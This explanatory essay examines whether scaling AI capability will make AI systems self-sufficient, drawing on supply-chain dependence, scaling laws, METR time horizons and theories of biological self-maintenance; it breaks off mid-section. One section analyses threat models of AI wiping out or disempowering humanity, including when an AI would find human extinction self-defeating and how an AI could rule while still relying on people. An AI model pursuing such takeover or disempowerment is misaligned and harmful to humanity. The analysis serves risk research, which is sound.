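# Whether Scaling AI Capability Yields Self-Sustaining Systems, and What Evidence Would Count Against the Doubt

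## What is being claimed when people say scaling will not make AI self-sustaining?

Scaling means improving an AI system by using more computation, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) during training, or more computation each time the model runs. Much of the progress in large language models, the systems behind chatbots and software agents, has come from scaling. Scaling increases capability, meaning what a system can do when people supply everything it needs to run. People have always supplied these things, so it is easy to forget that capability depends on them.

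A self-sustaining system maintains the conditions it needs to go on existing through its own activity. A bacterium, for example, takes in nutrients and makes the proteins and membranes it consists of. A pocket calculator does not maintain itself, and neither would one that was a million times faster. Some researchers think AI systems are like the calculator, in that scaling will make them better at tasks but leave them just as dependent on people for power, chips, money and legal standing. Others expect that sufficiently capable AI systems will no longer depend on people for these things.

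### What stands behind one answer

When someone types a question into a chatbot, processors in a data centre combine the text with billions of stored parameters to produce an answer one fragment at a time. The processors draw current from an external grid, and people run the power plants on that grid. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the long-run effects of AI, points out that countless parts along the way can break, and that people are essential to making the replacements. The processors themselves last about five to seven years. *L'IA dépendante de l'humanité pour sa survie ?* (Adrien, 2026) compares AI on Earth to an astronaut in space, who stays alive only because equipment supplies air and water.

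Replacing a worn-out processor takes a supply chain that crosses several continents. *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) lists the stages at which a few firms dominate. ASML has a unique position in extreme-ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuit patterns. TSMC is central to fabricating and packaging advanced chips, and a handful of Korean and US firms supply the fast memory. NVIDIA provides leading processors and their software, and a few very large companies operate the cloud platforms. AI Impacts notes that much of the know-how is in engineers' heads and that they pass it on through apprenticeship.

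An AI system also depends on a company to pay for its electricity and processors, sign contracts and answer for it in court. The model can do none of this in its own name. *The Agent Economy* (2026), which proposes giving AI agents their own financial tools, starts from the observation that today's agents cannot own assets, enter binding agreements or receive payments directly. A human intermediary holds the legal identity, the bank account or the cryptographic keys. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) call such agents "resource-dependent". A sponsor supplies the accounts, computing and means of payment, and can stop the agent by revoking its credentials.

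### Cotra's milestone

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, described in her newsletter, *Planned Obsolescence*, what the end of this dependence would look like. She calls it a self-sufficient AI population, which would include AI systems, the chips they run on, the industry that makes and powers those chips, and robots able to build and maintain that industry. To qualify, the AIs would have to be able to go on making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human "suddenly dropped dead".

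The word "indefinitely" makes this a demanding standard. Just to keep running, the AIs would have to repair and eventually replace the grid, the buildings and the machines. A data centre with its own solar farm and ten years of spare parts would not qualify, because it would fail once the parts ran out. To grow, the AIs might at first compress themselves so that more copies fit on the same hardware, but compression has limits. After that they would need to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centres and power sources. Over longer periods they would have to find new materials and energy as the old ones ran short, cope with the heat and pollution from their own industry, and prepare for rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

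Cotra's definition applies to a population of AIs and its equipment, so a model's test scores alone can't show whether it is met. Vitalik Buterin, the founder of the Ethereum blockchain, had earlier proposed something similar as a definition of artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual term for AI that matches people's abilities in general. According to Coinlive's report of his post, an AI counts as AGI if it could carry on civilisation independently after all humans disappeared, provided someone had uploaded it into a robot body. Buterin's definition assumes the robot body, while Cotra's depends on whether such bodies already exist and are at work. She describes a world in which AI could run everything, but people have kept the job of building and maintaining power plants for themselves. If everyone died, the AIs might not manage to build enough robots before the grid failed, though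 she allows that they might find some creative way out. The same AI could meet her definition in a world that had already automated its power plants.

Cotra counts this dependence on deployment as a strength of the definition. She expects AI companies, chip factories and their equipment makers to race to automate as soon as AI can do the work, so deployment would trail ability by a couple of years at most. Someone who expects a much longer lag disagrees with her substantively about the future, and a definition based on ability alone would hide that disagreement. *What will be left for us to work on?*, from the newsletter *AI as Normal Technology*, stresses this lag and splits the path from invention to effect into four stages: better methods, products built on them, early adoption, and the adaptation of whole organisations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes a similar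 distinction when discussing how people might lose control of AI. It treats dangerous capabilities as one condition, and a setting in which people have given the system access and opportunity as another.

Dependence also comes in degrees. *Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026), which considers machine industry in space, describes it as "neither binary nor permanent". In a conversation with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra suggested weaker milestones that may matter sooner, based on how many people a given population of AIs needs and whether those people need expertise or only the ability to do physical work under an AI's direction (Cotra and Lee, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*).

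### Three claims that need different evidence

"Scaling will not make AI self-sustaining" can express at least three beliefs, and they differ a good deal in strength.

The weakest claim is the present-dependence claim, that today's AI systems cannot sustain themselves without people. It can be settled by going through the supply chain from mine to data centre and checking who does the work at each link. Nobody has published the full map that Cotra would like to see, but in her conversation with Lee she guesses that keeping the current AI population going takes tens of millions of people. Lee agreed that the number is large. Cotra also thinks AI self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years. She sees no conflict between these beliefs, and there is none, because AI's dependence on people today is a poor guide to what later systems will be able to do.

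The insufficiency claim is a causal claim that scaling alone will not produce self-sustaining AI, and that a separate structural reorganisation would be needed in how AI systems are produced, maintained, funded and governed. Establishing this requires evidence of whether the human work that AI needs has shrunk as capability has grown, which a snapshot of today's supply chain cannot provide. Capability can grow without reducing the need for human work. In a later post in *Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra observes that if farmers gave up their machines, yields would probably fall by well over 90 percent, but if people stopped farming, output would fall by 100 percent, because the tractors would just sit there. Centuries of better machinery have enormously increased what machines contribute to farming without making them able to farm unaided. A surface-level gain is an improvement of this kind,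 which raises performance without changing the dependence on people.

Qu and colleagues claim that scaling is not enough to produce software agents that pay for their own operation. They write that the remaining barriers "are not resolved by scaling alone", and they name unreliability over long tasks, the lack of an objective check on success in open-ended settings, and the instability of systems that modify themselves. They still regard such agents as a near-term possibility. One can therefore accept their claim without expecting long timelines, because advances other than scaling might soon remove these barriers.

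The claim that scaling "alone" is insufficient is worth debating if it means that rising capability would not ordinarily lead to the reorganisation, either through companies automating their factories or through AI systems taking over the work themselves. Cotra denies this. Read literally, the claim is trivial, because training a model does not build power plants. Anyone who wants to test it therefore has to say in advance which changes count as consequences of scaling and which count as something extra. Otherwise its defenders can reclassify every success as "extra", and no evidence could count against the claim.

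The strongest claim is the impossibility claim, that no AI system of the present kind could ever sustain itself. Neither an inventory nor a trend can show this, because both concern what has happened so far. The claim needs an argument from principle that identifies something self-maintenance requires and shows that present-day AI cannot have it at any size. A single working counterexample would refute it. In *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, Jaeger (2023) argues that living things manufacture themselves and so have goals of their own, while algorithms receive their goals from outside, and that this holds "no matter how large or sophisticated its models". But Jaeger's argument is about agency and general intelligence. Applying it to self-sufficiency requires a further premise, that running mines and power stations without people takes agency in Jaeger's biological sense. A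 critic could accept everything Jaeger says about organisms and still reject that premise.

Lee's position is closer to the claim that scaling is insufficient than to the claim that self-sufficient AI is impossible, though the two are easy to confuse. He puts the chance that self-sufficient AI never arrives at 10 or 20 percent, but he declines to defend "never" as a thesis. He finds it plausible that machines with the endurance and self-repair of a human body would require "a different paradigm" that might take decades to develop.

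### Structure inside the model and around it

The word "structural" causes trouble of its own, because people use it for two unrelated things.

One objection concerns the system's inner design. Jaeger calls the architecture of current AI "too flat" because engineers keep software as separate from hardware as they can, so that any program can run on any suitable machine. In a cell, by contrast, the instructions and the material that carries them out are bound up together and rebuild each other. Theorists say a system has organisational closure when its parts and processes produce and maintain one another.

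The other is the arrangement of energy, production, money and law around the system. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) calls much of this "infrastructure", a term that covers chips, data centres, energy networks and the skilled labour that maintains them. It treats infrastructure as necessary for developing or deploying a capable model, and as a source of power over those who must rent it. "Structural reorganisation" in the insufficiency claim has this outer sense.

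A model's inner design and its surroundings could each change without the other. A language model of today's design could direct robots in every mine, factory and power plant on its supply chain, which would completely change its surroundings but leave its design the same. A radically new, lifelike architecture could run on rented processors in an ordinary data centre, where its owner could still switch it off by not paying the bill. Evidence that current models lack some feature of living cells is therefore of little use in predicting whether companies will automate chip-making, unless someone also shows that the automation depends on that feature.

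### Why the dependence matters

In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because their existence depended on ours, as ours does on the lower animals. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) opens with this passage and tests the idea with a mathematical model. In the model, shocks disable many related AI systems at once, and people restore them. If the AIs cannot restore themselves, a shrinking human population restores fewer of them, so their numbers and the harm they do both fall. Under the model's assumptions, AI then cannot drive the human population to zero. This protection does not ensure that people flourish, and it ends once AI can recover without help.

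The same thought appears in arguments about extinction. AI Impacts describes killing all humans as "suicide" for an AI that still needs the grid and the chip factories. Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a US policy research institute, reports in *Scientific American*'s *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that his team identified four things an AI would need to wipe out humanity, including the ability to carry on without human support. Korhonen (2026), in *KILL ALL HUMANS...and then what?*, models this with a small simulation of human industry, machine industry, and the computing that both can support. Computing drifts toward the level that the remaining industry can sustain. If the AI damages human industry before machine industry can replace it, all three can decline together. Because the parameters are illustrative, the simulation shows how this decline could happen but not how likely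 it is.

This gives an AI a reason to spare people, provided it has long-term goals and judges its situation correctly. AI Impacts acknowledges that an AI overestimating its ability to run a chip factory could still destroy both humanity and itself.

An AI's dependence on people does not ensure that they stay in charge, either. Butler's own comparison illustrates this, since humans rely on other animals and still rule them. Cotra thinks it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it securely while still needing people for key physical tasks. Lee can imagine a society in which an AI makes all the high-level decisions and people with cameras and earpieces carry them out, a decade or more before robots could replace those people, though he doubts they would put up with it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats permanent disempowerment as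 a separate outcome from extinction that could happen even while people survive and prosper. Self-sufficiency is close to a precondition for an AI that aims to outlive humanity, but much less necessary for one that aims to govern it.

Bargaining power lies between those extremes. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) models people and AI as two parties dividing one unit of resources. People receive a share x, and κ is the AI's capability, measured as its output per unit of resources. The AI works at full productivity only if people receive enough to keep up their labour, institutions and infrastructure. Otherwise it works at a fraction θ of full productivity, where θ measures its independence from people and runs from 0 to 1. If the AI works alone with all the resources, it produces κθ. If it makes a deal that sustains people, it produces κ(1 − x). An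 AI that cares nothing for people therefore gains from the deal only when κ(1 − x) > κθ, or x < 1 − θ.

The condition no longer depends on capability. If θ is 0.2, the AI does better by trading than it would alone as long as people receive less than 80 percent of the resources. If θ is 1, it has no reason to trade, whatever share it is offered. People might have other leverage, such as the ability to harm the AI's interests if bargaining fails, but exchange alone would leave them room for the same deals with a vastly more capable AI that remained just as dependent. Mohseni expects that room to shrink, on the assumption that independence rises with capability, through AI that can do all human work or robots that close the supply chain for computing. This assumption is not derived from the model, and people who make the insufficiency claim dispute it.

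## Do the gains from scaling stay on the surface?

Mohseni assumes that independence rises with capability, which is hard to judge without knowing what kind of capability scaling produces. Critics who call the gains superficial may mean that a larger model imitates more of what people have written without getting better at thinking, which is a separate issue from whether it depends on people. Nearly all the published measurements assess how well models think.

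### What a scaling law predicts

A language model first goes through pretraining, in which it learns to predict each next fragment of an enormous amount of text. Researchers score its predictions with a number called the loss, which is the average of −log p over many fragments, where p is the probability the model gave to the fragment that came next. A model that was always certain and always right would have a loss of zero.

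In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, from 2020, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues found that loss falls along a smooth curve as training computation grows:

L(C) = (C₀ / C)^α

Here C is the amount of computation, C₀ is a constant that the researchers fit to their data, and α is about 0.05 when model size and data grow in the best proportion. Multiplying the computation by ten multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, so the loss drops by about 11 percent. The next tenfold increase cuts the remaining loss by another 11 percent. Halving the loss would take roughly a million (2^20) times as much computation. Later versions of the formula add a constant, because some of what people write is unpredictable and no model can reduce the loss to zero.

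The formula describes only prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, thinks prediction is still central, because most other techniques in modern AI harness an intelligence that comes from training a good predictor. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model attempts tasks and developers' software rewards it for doing well.

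Pretraining loss misses large gains in capability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, studied reasoning models whose parameters anyone can download. Among those with equal loss, capability scores still rose about half as fast as they did at the frontier of all these models. The loss also doesn't reveal which skills a model will have. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which values of the loss.

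### The drop in loss since early 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI published the losses of 13 base models it had trained since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, METR, 2026) reports that the trend bent sharply in February 2026, when the decline in loss sped up from about 0.022 a year to about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Under a power law with steadily growing computation, the decline would gradually slow.

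overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) lists some of the values: about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for the model that started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gives to the correct next fragment rose from about 37 percent to 47 percent. That looks like a small change for the distance between a chatbot of 2022 and a model that settles open problems, though later training contributed to the distance too.

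Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, takes the figures to confirm that pretraining has not plateaued. The same figures also show that pretraining contributed little for a long time. Mowshowitz sees hardly any difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. He infers that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from training after pretraining and from reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

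The bend may have a fairly ordinary explanation. In *gw's Shortform*, a comment thread on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem, applied two years of human research all at once, and used its accumulated computing power. If so, much of the drop is catching up, and one shouldn't extend the steep line far into the future. The drop would also be a poor test of scaling alone, since new ideas and more computation arrived together. More basically, the philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of how OpenAI measured it, though Mowshowitz, who reports this worry, doubts it. OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of unseen code is small.

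### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

Loss is far removed from what people want AI to do. METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced, is a more direct measure. It is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes with a 50% success rate.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the group pays skilled professionals to attempt a large set of tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks it takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts as the human time. The AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its results. With human time on a logarithmic scale, the curve has the form

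P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where P(t) is the chance that the agent completes a task that takes a person time t, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon is h, because P is exactly one half when t equals h.

A horizon of 27 hours describes how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended. When agents succeed, they usually finish several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour problems don't make a thousand-hour task, because many agents could do them side by side. Success also varies more from task to task than the smooth curve suggests. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

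Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months, or slightly more than tripling each year. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the doubling time at about 3.6 months, or a tenfold increase each year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

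Forecasters have struggled to keep up. In January 2026, Cotra's middle estimate for the end of the year was 24 hours. By March a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had scored about 12 hours, and Cotra called the forecast much too conservative in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026). The November result is close to the original forecast, although METR changed the tasks in between. The measurements were also always very uncertain, with a range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6.

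Several people have tested how reliable the measure is. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for errors in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent. The horizons themselves were much less certain, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-examined 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, which would cast doubt on any statement about "how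 much better" a model has become.

These objections weaken claims about speed. They do less to support the view that models are only getting better at imitation. That view depends on which tasks models can do, and a model that often completes a skilled engineer's full day of work is doing something its predecessors could not.

### Results that nobody had written down

Imitation could still account for a lot of programming, since so much code resembles other code. It is a weaker explanation for open problems in mathematics, which have no published solution to copy. In May 2026, The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that an internal OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof.

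By July a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had shown that the Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions. The conjecture says that if a polynomial map's Jacobian determinant, which tracks how the map stretches space near each point, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map can undo the first. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that the counterexample takes very little time to verify, and that a brute-force search would have been highly unlikely to find it.

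Some researchers doubt that language models can produce anything truly new. In an interview for Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, Yuan Cao, who runs the startup Unreasonable Labs, compares them to a net that gets denser with more data and parameters but will always have holes. Even if the Jacobian counterexample merely recombined known techniques, as Cao could argue, much of human mathematics does the same, and it is odd to call recombination superficial if it can overturn a conjecture that had stood for decades.

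### Reliability and judgement

Most work depends on a model's reliability as well as its best results, such as famous proofs. Small error rates compound over long jobs. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, calculates that if each step succeeds 99 percent of the time, a job of 100 steps succeeds only 36.6 percent of the time. At 95 percent per step, the figure is 0.6 percent. This assumes that errors are independent and that no one catches them along the way. An agent will do better to the extent that it notices and repairs its own mistakes.

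The larger gap concerns judgement. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, by the researchers Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, also from November 2026, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Training helps explain the gap, because reinforcement learning needs something to reward, and a computer can check in moments whether code passes its tests or a proof is valid, while nobody can check a research direction or a business plan that fast. The research group Epoch AI found that AI progress had accelerated on three metrics, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and cautioned that progress on harder-to-check tasks might not have sped up in the same way.

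METR has also tried to measure progress on tasks that are hard to verify. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR now rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year earlier the best rating was "clearly below the bar".

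Results on everyday professional work are also discouraging. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for employees, even though two of them lead its capability index. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google with the horizons that general capability scores would suggest for METR's tasks. At 80 percent reliability, the suggested horizons were 33 times longer than those on real work at OpenAI and 41 times longer than those at Google.

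The gains are very uneven, and METR itself warns against extending its trend to all human work. But uneven gains aren't necessarily shallow. AI can improve at both its stronger and weaker skills while the gap between them widens, and METR's ratings of test design suggest that this is happening.

### Does AI need a different inner design?

Some researchers think the remaining gaps come from the design of language models and that more computation won't close them. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has said that scaling language models will not lead to human-level AI. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder whose early work helped show the power of scaling, thinks the age of scaling ran from 2020 to 2025 and that the field has returned to an age of research, "just with big computers". The publication Transformer quotes both and explains the reasons.

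One reason the gains from scaling may stay on the surface is that a model stops learning when its training ends. Developers freeze its parameters, so it can use only what they already encode and the text it is given. A technician who works at a power station for a year learns its quirks, but a model used there for a year would have the same parameters at the end, even if it could consult notes about the station. The missing ability, which researchers call continual learning, would give a model a lasting memory of its own experience.

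Machines also need far more experience than people do to learn a skill. A reporter for Transformer got a driving licence in Florida after 50 hours of supervised driving. The system that drives Waymo's robotaxis has covered more than 200 million miles, plus billions in simulation, and still sometimes drives in circles. LeCun wants a system that predicts events in an abstract form, without reproducing every word or pixel, alongside another that acts and learns from the consequences. A robot running an early version moved objects it had never seen when told to. David Silver, who led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, has raised more than $1 billion to build systems that learn entirely from their own experience.

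The evidence is mixed on whether language models already form a picture of the world. Researchers trained a small model on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it the board, and found a representation of the board in its internal activity. Others trained models to give nearly flawless driving directions in New York and found that the models' internal map was full of impossible streets.

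The reply to LeCun and Sutskever rests mostly on past progress. Weak reasoning looked like a gap of this kind, and developers narrowed it by adding reinforcement learning on checkable problems to the same sort of model. Reasoning jumped from GPT-4o to o3, for example, while pretraining loss hardly changed. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, thinks existing techniques might scale to AGI with some innovation, and gives roughly even odds that one or two big ideas are still missing. The alternatives are also unproven. The head of one company that builds world models, which simulate how an environment responds to actions, compares today's general-purpose versions to GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Unreasonable Labs presented a butterfly-wing lattice as an early success for its hybrid design, but when Transformer's staff gave Claude Opus 4.8 the same brief, it produced something similar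 that they thought looked passable.

The record is a reason to expect further gaps to close, but continual learning may be harder than reasoning was. Reinforcement learning worked so well on mathematics because a checker could grade millions of attempts. Experience on the job comes slowly, and often nobody knows for months whether a decision was right. Even if a developer built a language model that could update its own parameters as it worked, LeCun's supporters could call it a new design and his critics could call it modest engineering on top of scaling. The result could settle the dispute only if both sides had agreed beforehand how to classify such a change.

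### A version that evidence could refute

Liang's paper is useful here because it says what would prove it wrong. It asks how much human effort it takes to direct an AI agent as the task grows. A task consists of E small decisions, and a fraction ν of them are novel, meaning that the agent can't reliably guess what the person wants. For those, the person has to say. People also spend effort on checking results, correcting errors, and breaking the task into pieces, at costs per decision of c_v, c_c and c_d. Total human effort is then

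H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

A better agent lowers the numbers in the brackets, but unless they all fall to zero, a task twice as large still takes twice the human effort. In one of Liang's simulations, with 30 percent of decisions novel, human effort was 0.84 units per decision. A much more accurate agent that caught most of its own errors reduced this to 0.36, but effort still grew in proportion to the task's size.

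The simulation can't confirm the theory, since it has the same assumptions built in. Liang calls the derivation "essentially bookkeeping", so whether the theory applies to real systems depends on its assumptions, and Liang goes through what would happen if each one failed. Automatic checking could remove almost all the effort of verification, as it already has for code with good tests and for formal proofs. A single high-level instruction might settle many smaller decisions at once. Liang thinks the framework is most likely to fail on its assumption that agents don't learn during a task. Suppose an agent did learn, so that the chance of needing help on decision number t fell as 1/t. The expected number of requests over the whole task would be 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/E, which grows only as fast as the logarithm of E. For 5,000 decisions that makes about nine requests, compared with 1,500 if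 ν stayed at 0.3. The effort of checking each decision would have to shrink as well, or the total would still grow in proportion to the number of decisions.

Anyone with access to real projects could test this by recording how many hours people spend directing an agent on open-ended tasks of different sizes but similar novelty. If the hours grew much more slowly than the size of the tasks, Liang's theory would fail. The advance most likely to cause this is continual learning, which LeCun's side says is missing.

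The mathematical proofs complicate Liang's argument a little. Liang's "novelty" is about what a person wants, and in mathematics that may take one sentence to state, however original the answer. If a computer can also check the answer, people could need to do little work even at the frontier of knowledge. Liang's expectation that AI will be held back on frontier research looks more secure for fields in which people have to judge the results.

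Even if Liang's theory were well confirmed, it would not show that AI must remain dependent on people. The theory covers agents that carry out someone else's wishes. Liang explicitly excludes agents that pursue their own goals, because they need nobody to specify those goals. That exclusion would apply to an AI population that ran its own mines after all humans had died. Liang also excludes physical work, which accounts for most human effort in many industries.

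### Better thinking and outside dependence

If the next models learned on the job, remembered what they learned, and hardly ever made mistakes, the claim that scaling produces only clever imitation would be false. Results in mathematics already make it look wrong as a general description. But people would still have to supply the electricity, replace the processors and pay the bills. For self-sufficiency, all of these gains in thinking could be superficial, because none of them alone removes a person from the supply chain. The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture was a remarkable result, but it did not reduce the number of technicians the data centre needed.

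A model's weaknesses don't prove that it will stay dependent on people, either. A bacterium can maintain itself without being able to do arithmetic. Running an industry without people may require much less than general intelligence in some respects and much more reliability in others. Equipment that runs unattended for years needs a controller that seldom errs and rarely repeats a mistake, so the accumulation of small errors and the lack of continual learning are more relevant to dependence than a failure to prove a theorem would be. Fixing those weaknesses would remove one obstacle to automating a power station, but people would still have to build the robots and put them to work.

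## Does self-maintenance need a kind of organisation that capability does not supply?

Theoretical biologists have spent more than half a century trying to explain how something as simple as a bacterium keeps itself going. Most of their theories explain this by the way a cell's parts make and repair one another, which takes no great intelligence. Critics of AI have taken up these theories because they seem to explain how a system could become enormously capable and stay just as dependent on people. As an argument about self-sufficiency, this assumes both that scaling doesn't produce the organisation found in cells and that a self-sufficient AI population would need it.

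### How a cell makes itself

The Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela coined the word autopoiesis in the early 1970s, from the Greek for "self" and "producing". As Beer explains in *A Factory that Makes Itself*, scientists who tried to define life usually listed either its ingredients or its typical features, such as growth and reproduction. Maturana and Varela looked instead at how the processes inside a cell depend on each other.

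A cell takes in nutrients, which its enzymes (proteins that speed up particular reactions) turn into new components, including fatty molecules that gather into a membrane. The membrane holds the enzymes and their raw materials close enough together for the reactions to continue, and the reactions replace the membrane as it wears. If either failed, the other would soon fail too. Luisi's *What is life* (2015) stresses that the cell makes its own boundary. Varela's formal definition, reproduced in P2P Foundation's *Autopoetic Systems*, therefore requires the components both to keep regenerating the network of processes that produced them and to make that network a distinct unit in space.

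An oil refinery has a boundary and a dense network of processes, but it produces fuel, while contractors build its pipes and walls. A data centre is similar. It produces text, code and proofs, and only some of the code becomes part of the data centre.

### Who repairs the repairers?

The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen arrived at a similar idea by thinking about repair. Cells fix damage to their DNA, but the repair machinery also gets damaged, so it needs its own repair system, which needs another, and so on. *Robustness during Aging* describes Rosen's solution to this regress, in which the chain of repairers forms a loop. Rosen borrowed Aristotle's term "efficient cause" for whatever brings about a change, as opposed to the material that changes. A system is closed to efficient causation if it makes every part of itself that makes or repairs something.

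*A Simple Self-Maintaining Metabolic System* shows how such a loop could work with three ingredients, S, T and U, supplied from outside. A catalyst called STU joins S and T into a product, ST. STU decays, and growth would also dilute it, so a second process uses U to make more. That process also needs a catalyst, which a third cycle supplies. The loop needs no outside machinery, though it would stop if any of the three ingredients ran out.

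Rosen's regress is a useful way to think about automating a data centre. Suppose a company replaces its technicians with robots that swap out broken processors. The robots will break too, so people will have to repair them or build other robots to do it. Each new layer of robots shifts the human work to maintaining that layer, but doesn't end it. The regress ends only when the robots can make and repair robots like themselves, along with the tools and parts they need to do so.

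### Closure of constraints

Rosen's account is very abstract and leaves out where the energy for this making comes from. Maël Montévil, Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno filled that gap with a theory built on constraints. A constraint steers a process without being altered by it. *An applied mathematician's perspective on Rosennean Complexity* (2017) gives as examples an enzyme, which steers a reaction, and blood vessels, which steer the flow of oxygen.

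Energy does no useful work without constraints. Petrol burning in an open dish only warms the air, but inside an engine's cylinder it pushes a piston. The cylinder slowly wears out and the engine can't make another, whereas a cell uses some of the work to rebuild its constraints. *Is the Emergence of Life an Expected Phase Transition* (2024) illustrates this with three constraints, A, B and C, which together channel energy into work that rebuilds all three. Theorists call this closure of constraints.

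This kind of organisation separates cells from other things that keep themselves going for a while. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it, so its processes sustain each other, but it doesn't make its own wick. *Studying self-organisation across the biosphere with process-enablement graphs* (2024) classes candles and tornadoes as systems whose processes form a loop but whose constraints may not. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, object for the same reason to any definition of agency that requires only stability, since a flame, a hurricane and a thermostat would all meet it.

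According to *A heterogenetic theory of living systems* (2026), autopoiesis, Rosen's closure and closure of constraints all take the form of a fixed-point condition. One can write a simple version of it as

R(C) = C

where C is the set of constraints a system needs in order to run, and R(C) is the set it rebuilds when it runs with them. For a cell the two sets match. For an AI data centre, C includes the processors, the cooling system, the transformers, the building and the model's parameters. If all the people left, R(C) would contain some software, which an AI can rewrite or restore from backups, and almost nothing else.

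The equation states the theoretical case against scaling most clearly. A larger model improves one item in C, but it doesn't add an electrical transformer or a processor to R(C). However, the equation doesn't specify what the constraints are made of. If robots and chip factories joined the system and could rebuild everything in it, including themselves, R(C) would equal C without any living cells. Engineers who design self-reproducing factories use a related measure, material closure, which is the share of its own parts that a production system can make.

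### Three conditions for agency

Some philosophers think that self-maintenance is also what makes something an agent, a thing that acts and isn't merely moved. In *Defining Agency* (2009), Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde propose three conditions that an agent must meet.

To be an individual, a system must distinguish itself from its surroundings through its own activity. A gas in a bottle doesn't do this, because the bottle sets its boundary. The paper draws on the philosopher Hans Jonas, who held that organisms have an identity of their own, unlike artefacts, whose identity comes from people.

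Normativity requires the system's behaviour to succeed or fail by standards that come from the system. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from the person's own body but do not meet this condition, because they serve none of the person's goals.

Interactional asymmetry requires the system itself to adjust its relationship with its environment. A kitten that needs warmth has an identity and a standard of its own, but when its mother warms it, she makes the adjustment. A bacterium that swims toward sugar meets all three conditions.

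The asymmetry is surprisingly hard to pin down, because physical influence runs both ways. Barandiaran and colleagues write the state of the agent as S and the state of the environment as E:

dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

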